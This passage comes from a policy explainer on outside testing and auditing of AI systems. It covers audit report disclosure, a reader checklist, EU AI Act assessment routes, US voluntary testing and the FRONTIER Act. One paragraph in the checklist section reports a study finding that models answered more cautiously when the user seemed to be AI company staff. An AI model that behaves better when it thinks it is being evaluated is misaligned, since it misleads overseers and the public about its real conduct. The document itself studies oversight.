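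The opt-in is a greater weakness. A company that expects a bad result can stay out, so the public sees mostly favourable reports, as it did in New York. Buyers could counter this by refusing to deal with vendors that stay out, but only large buyers have that power. The clearinghouse would also face political pressure. The Federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made US agencies less independent, which is one reason it wants private auditors to do the testing and the government to supervise them.

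None of this is available to hospitals or employers yet. The most useful substitute is for them to choose the evaluator themselves, pay a fixed fee and have someone else repeat a small sample of the tests.

### Audit cards

Most reports do not contain enough information to answer the seven questions. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form that would provide it. The form covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout the form, the auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

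The researchers scored 20 reports on leading AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluation covered, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and payment. Only three included any information about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and these mostly described the people hired for comparison with the model. The seven reports from outside evaluators, such as METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute, all scored zero for selection and payment. No report specified when its findings would lapse.

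These scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the testing was, so a sloppy evaluator could still fill in every box. The sample is also nearly two years old, and METR's 2026 report on OpenAI described its terms at length. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the form takes time, which a small team with a week of access may not have, and that readers often cannot verify the answers. The form may be most useful for showing readers what a report omits, such as who paid, so that they can ask about it.

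### A checklist for readers

A buyer who has ten minutes with a report could look for the following.

| Item | What the report should state | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact version, its settings, the dates of the data and when the finding lapses | Only a product name |
| Access | What the evaluator could query, read and ask, and for how long | "Full access" without a list |
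| Exclusions | The groups, uses and records left out, with numbers | The groups do not add up to the total |
| Redactions | Who could remove text, what they removed and whether it affects a conclusion | A public summary of a private report |
| Funding | The payer, the terms, and any other business between the two | "Independent" without details |
| Headline | The same product, measure and population as the test | "Free from bias", "detects all weapons" |

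In 86% of the New York audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer started using the tool, and in 62% they could not find which jobs it was used for. A few audits did not name the auditor.

For general-purpose models, the access line should also record who the evaluator appeared to be to the model. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be on an AI company's staff, according to Krywko. An evaluator who works under a company login might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

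To check for redactions, a reader can write to the evaluator and ask whether a longer version exists and whether the vendor's description is right. Asking would have revealed Evolv's private report, or at least a refusal to discuss it, and it did reveal the error about the British test.

The headline claim takes the least expertise to check. The reader can summarize in one sentence what the evaluator did and found, then compare it with the vendor's claim. For HireVue, the summary would have been: "An auditor we hired examined one assessment for early-career applicants and found no serious bias problem; we control the full report." For Evolv, it would have been: "The scanner scored well overall and missed 10 large knives in 24 attempts." A school that knew this could still have bought the scanner and kept its metal detectors too.

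## What laws require and what reformers and companies propose

Most vendors have no legal duty to let an outsider test their systems, apart from narrow rules such as New York City's hiring law and the terms US agencies put in their contracts, so there may be no report for readers to check. Governments have begun to write broader rules, which differ in which systems need a test, who runs it, what the tester may see, and how the tester must treat the vendor's secrets.

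### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if people use it for certain sensitive purposes, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, or if it is part of a product that already needs outside approval, as many medical devices do. The vendor of a high-risk system must show that it meets requirements for data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, among others.

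For most of the sensitive purposes, the vendor assesses itself, with no outsider taking part, under a procedure in the Act's Annex VI. It checks its quality management, reviews its technical documents, and confirms that it designed the system and plans to monitor it as those documents describe. A European employer that buys a tool like HireVue's will therefore receive a declaration that the vendor signed about its own product.

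Annex VII requires an assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that an EU country has approved to assess products. It applies to biometric systems, such as face recognition, if the vendor has not fully followed the official technical standards. A vendor that has followed them may choose to assess itself. For medical devices and similar products, the body that already approves the product also checks the AI. A sepsis alert that counts as a medical device may therefore get an outside assessment that a hiring tool does not.

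The notified body gets access in stages, starting with the technical documents and, where its task requires it, full access to the training, validation and test data, possibly by remote connection. If the vendor's tests do not satisfy it, it can ask for more or run its own. It may see the trained model and its parameters only after all other reasonable means have failed, and it must give reasons. These stages protect the vendor's most valuable files and suit most questions about accuracy. They work less well if the notified body suspects that the vendor has swapped the model's answers, because it could inspect the model, which can reveal a swap, only after exhausting methods that cannot detect one.

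Article 78, the Act's confidentiality provision, allows authorities to request only strictly necessary data and requires them to delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the damage from a later break-in, but an authority that has deleted its test data cannot rerun the test after an update to the AI system.

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The requirements will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by another law firm, Cuatrecasas. Most systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design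 changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to start selling early.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply with them. For models that could cause harm on a large scale, the Code calls for outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe, or the developer looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Companies that sign also promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow basic rules and publish their findings. The developer still chooses the evaluator. The Code's term "appropriate" access is also open to interpretation, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels.

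The exception for developers that find no evaluator could become important, because the field is small. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations that can easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to build a market for assessors with grants and competitions, and to expand governments' own testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on which evaluators should count as qualified and independent.

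The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself. According to *Article 92*, a page in its online guide to the Act, it can do so if the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer complies, or if it wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, sets out what the developer then has to provide.

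This is the deepest access that any current AI testing rule described here allows. The Commission sets the deadline and can specify how fast the model must respond. It can ask for source code, weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. It can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, which is close to what evaluators asked for in their open letter two months later. It can also require the developer to switch off any logging of the Commission's access, to avoid revealing the test questions. But the developer still runs the computers, so the Commission has to trust that the logging is off.

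If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. Excluding everyone who has had one would leave few candidates, because most evaluators with experience of the leading models have. A developer may object to an expert if it gives reasons.

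Experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission must assess their security before appointing them. If a case may lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a version of the document without the secrets, and describe what it removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. The Commission can also disclose a genuine secret for an overriding interest, after giving the company a week to object.

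These powers are for investigations, so most models will reach the market without a Commission test. But in urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

US federal testing of general-purpose models depends on developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains that the agreements cover tests before and after release. Developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and staff from across the government can take part, in classified settings if necessary. By the time the agreements were signed, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased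 models.

Unlike most private evaluators, government testers can check whether a model helps with a weapon without revealing the right answer to the developer or a contractor, and they do not depend on the developer for income. But the agreements focus on national security risks and voluntary product improvements, so they do not give customers a test report.

An executive order of June 2, 2026 encourages developers to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier outline set the limit at 90 days, and that the order explicitly rules out licensing or approval requirements. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified benchmarks.

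The White House does not plan to publish the framework for these reviews. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only companies that may take part will know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There is a good case for hiding the test questions, but it is much harder to justify hiding who runs the tests, how long they last, and what happens after a bad result.

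Participation may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. According to Forlini, the government in effect took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market in June by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. Other developers now know the government has a way to stop a release.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

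1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company repairs any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone else.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

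The third layer settles only one of the four questions: which companies need an audit. It does not specify who counts as independent, what the auditor may see, or how to handle secrets. Desai points out that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Unlike Desai, Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, does not sell assessments. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

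The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Their deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, so they may hire the auditors before they have settled the standards for the audit. That would make it easy to agree on a scope that suits the companies.

### The FRONTIER Act

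US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, want to require outside checks. Their first attempt was a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) dates to June 4, 2026. According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the draft called for audits twice a year by licensed "independent verification organisations" and protected these verifiers from lawsuits.

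In July they moved this part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent it to committee on July 23. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

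The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains two kinds of checks, both of which apply only to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations.

| | Compliance audit | Licensed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years |
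| Question | Did the company follow its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the company's practices good enough? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Tester | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | A verifier licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer |

A company with a weak framework could pass the first check by following it faithfully, so the second matters more. It requires a verifier to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If $B$ is the value of the benefits, $p$ the probability of a disaster and $L$ the loss it would cause, the simplest version of this standard is

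$$B > pL.$$

Suppose a model offers $2 billion in benefits but might contribute to a disaster costing $500 billion. A verifier who puts the probability at one in 1,000 calculates an expected loss of $500 million and approves the model. Another who puts it at one in 100 calculates a loss of $5 billion and rejects it. Tests can seldom tell such small probabilities apart, so two honest verifiers could examine the same evidence and disagree.

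The bill would give both licensed verifiers and compliance auditors unredacted records and access to staff and systems, as far as their work reasonably requires. For licensed verification, the developer's security rules must be "narrowly tailored", and the report must describe any important limit on access. The compliance audit has weaker protection, because the developer may confine the auditor to its premises and restrict note-taking, and the bill does not require those restrictions to be narrow. In the Pickett case, an offer to inspect the code with handwritten notes was of little use to the defence.

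The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each report within 30 days. It must explain what kind of material it removed and why. If the federal attorney general or a participating state's attorney general thinks the developer removed too much from a verifier's report, the Commerce Department reviews the redaction, and federal officials can see the full text. This is much better than OpenAI's contract with METR because someone other than the company decides whether a redaction is justified. But the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public cannot request more than the developer publishes.

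A verifier that finds an imminent danger has 72 hours to notify the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model. A developer that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $1 million a day. A full year of maximum fines would equal about 22% of average annual revenue for the smallest company under licensed verification, but less than 0.1% for a company with revenue of $400 billion a year.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which advocates regulation, calls for a stronger bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The bill would take effect slowly. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the department would have until July to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the department had licensed one.

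### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report how far outsiders took part in assessing a model, but it does not require them to use outside assessors. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that many state and foreign rules call for published frameworks, often redacted.

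New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on disclosure. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on LessWrong, argues that confidentiality agreements between developers and assessors should never keep findings from a regulator. This would do companies little harm, because a regulator can have its own duty of secrecy. Without such a rule, an assessor under OpenAI's published contract terms might need the company's permission to report a serious fault to the state.

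By early June 2026, the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315. According to IAPP, the bill differs from the California and New York laws by requiring independent audits.

California legislators have also proposed an incentive for voluntary certification. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes SB 813, which would give companies some protection from liability if they chose to be certified by an independent organisation. The bill stalled in 2025. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the bill's author agreed in June 2026 to align it with AB 1405, another bill on outside assessors. Liability protection gives companies a reason to seek certification, but it may make it harder for people harmed by a certified product to win compensation, and a lawsuit is sometimes the only way to see how the product works.

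### Trade agreements and source code

Some trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code. Negotiators added these limits because companies feared that foreign governments would make them hand over technology in return for permission to sell. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, forbids each country to require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using software from the other two.

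The agreement makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case if they guard against unauthorised disclosure. Mexico could examine the code of an American hiring tool after complaints about it. A law that required every such tool to submit its code before sale would probably break the agreement, although Mexico could argue that each review was a "specific examination". The agreement thus restricts checks before deployment more than checks afterwards.

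Other agreements set different limits. The main Pacific trade pact, the CPTPP, covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The EU-UK agreement has exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect users' safety online, and it leaves buyers free to negotiate access to code in a contract.

These clauses do not prevent a government from testing the running system or asking for error rates and complaint records. It is unclear whether they cover model weights. Weights are numbers produced by training, not instructions written by a programmer, but a company could argue that the weights express an algorithm. In 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a source-code clause in World Trade Organization talks, saying it wanted room to regulate, and the 2024 text contained no such clause.

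### How the main rules compare

| Rule | Who needs a test | Who tests | Access | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex VI | Hiring, credit and most other listed uses, from December 2027 | The vendor | Its own files | No outsider sees them |
| AI Act, Annex VII | Some biometric systems; regulated products follow a similar route | A notified body | Documents and data; the model as a last resort | Article 78 |
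| Commission evaluation | General-purpose models under investigation | The Commission or its experts | Up to what employees have | Article 78 and security checks on experts |
| CAISI agreements | Models from companies that sign | US government staff | Can include models without safeguards | Classified settings if needed |
| White House accord | Controls at six companies | An auditor the company hires | Not defined | Not defined |
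| FRONTIER Act (not law) | Controls and practices at the largest developers | A licensed verifier the developer hires | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Security rules and redacted reports |

### Four ways to organise outside testing

Most proposals follow one of four models, though the FRONTIER Act mixes several of them.

| Model | Supporters | Best argument | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
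| Mandatory audits with deep access | Many evaluators and researchers | A company that expects a bad result cannot stay out | More people hold secrets that a single leak could expose |
| Voluntary, confidential testing | The White House | It can start at once, and companies may share more in private | A company can withdraw, and buyers learn almost nothing |
| Licensed private verifiers | Fathom, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors | Competing verifiers can update methods faster than a legislature | Developers can choose the most lenient one |
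| Disclosure alone | California's and New York's legislatures | It is cheap and reveals few secrets | Readers cannot check what the company wrote |

Supporters of deep access can point to New York City's hiring law, under which employers could choose not to post bad audits. Compulsory audits prevent this only if the regulator knows which companies must be audited, which is easy with a handful of AI developers but very hard with thousands of employers.

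Voluntary testing has produced results, including CAISI's 40 evaluations and METR's company-wide risk report. The Frontier Model Forum's members also use outside assessors. The Forum says outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it, and are most useful when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability or when a test needs classified knowledge. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the company to decide when outside assessment is needed, and a company in a hurry may decide too late.

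The case for licensed verifiers comes mainly from Fathom, a non-profit that also supported California's SB 813. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares verification to an independent crash test rather than an audit of paperwork. The FRONTIER Act's wording is looser. It requires verifiers to judge the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and repairs, and leaves the methods to a plan that the Commerce Department approves. Fathom praises the bill for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice.

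Revocation is a weak check on rare events. Suppose the models approved by a careful verifier have a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and those approved by a careless one have a 2% chance. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10% for the careful verifier and 18% for the careless one. Most likely neither will have had any, and the government will not be able to tell them apart. Developers can choose the careless verifier, which may be cheaper and quicker. The bill's protection from lawsuits removes another reason for care, although without it few firms might risk liability for a catastrophe.

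The FRONTIER Act does contain a better check, under which the Commerce Department may order another assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. The Gujarat pollution experiment combined such repeat checks with random assignment of auditors and payment from a common fund. The Act requires neither random assignment nor a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would have similar assignment and payment rules, but only for companies that opt in. Combining those rules with the Act's compulsory assessments would remove the main weakness of each proposal.

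Disclosure works best when outsiders can test what a company publishes. NTIA notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. Outsiders have no comparable right to see the internal records behind a developer's safety framework, so readers mostly have to take the framework on trust.

### Leaks, cost and delay

Companies' fear of leaks is more relevant to how evaluators should test a system than to whether they should test it. A law could require evaluators to maintain strong security, as the Commission's regulation does, without reducing what they may examine.

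Cost is a weaker objection from the largest developers. If a very thorough audit cost $5 million a year, three years of audits would cost $15 million, or 0.15% of the $10 billion in AI spending that triggers licensed verification under the FRONTIER Act. For a small company selling one medical tool, even $300,000 could be too much. Desai warns that assessments small firms cannot afford would leave gaps in the market, and wants expectations to match the risk. A small vendor could meet a cheaper duty, such as letting each customer run a silent trial.

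Companies worry about delay because a rival may release first. Before signing the executive order, Trump cancelled an event for an earlier version and told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. Fortune (2026) reported that a longer review might have seemed too burdensome for such a competitive industry. Thirty calendar days include about 21 working days, close to the 20 that Charnock and colleagues consider the minimum for a serious evaluation. The cut from 90 days to "up to 30" therefore still left room for useful work if developers use all 30 days, but the wording also allows them to hand over a model the day before release.

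A rule can also avoid most of the delay by separating assessment from launch. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers assess a developer continuously, and the developer can release models without waiting for their approval. So a dangerous model may be in use before anyone outside the company has finished examining it. Fathom's comparison of earlier proposals shows that supporters disagree about the government's power to stop a model. The June draft let attorneys general ask a court to stop one, Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block a model that an outside assessment found unacceptable, and OpenAI's plan gave the government only an advisory role.

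### What an outside assessment needs to cover

A scheme that solves all these problems can still examine the wrong things. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology says that a useful scheme must not overlook the most consequential ways risks arise or the harms that affect people most. It adds that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring more varied expertise. But assessors still struggle to build tests that measure what they are meant to measure, and to predict how people will use a system.

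The US proposals for general-purpose models poorly cover the harms most people are likely to face. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects 100,000 applicants falls outside the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophe, because the harm does not come from a single incident and nobody has died. A sepsis alert that misses four in ten patients across hundreds of hospitals also falls outside the definition. The EU's high-risk rules cover both products, but let the hiring tool's vendor assess its own product.

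For these products, a narrower law could help more than a new class of auditors. Congress could void contract terms that stop customers from publishing test results. US rules under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 already limit such clauses for certified health-record software, protecting customers' comments on matters such as usability, security and their experience of using it. Extending that protection to hiring, lending and policing tools would not require vendors to hand over code, weights or training data.
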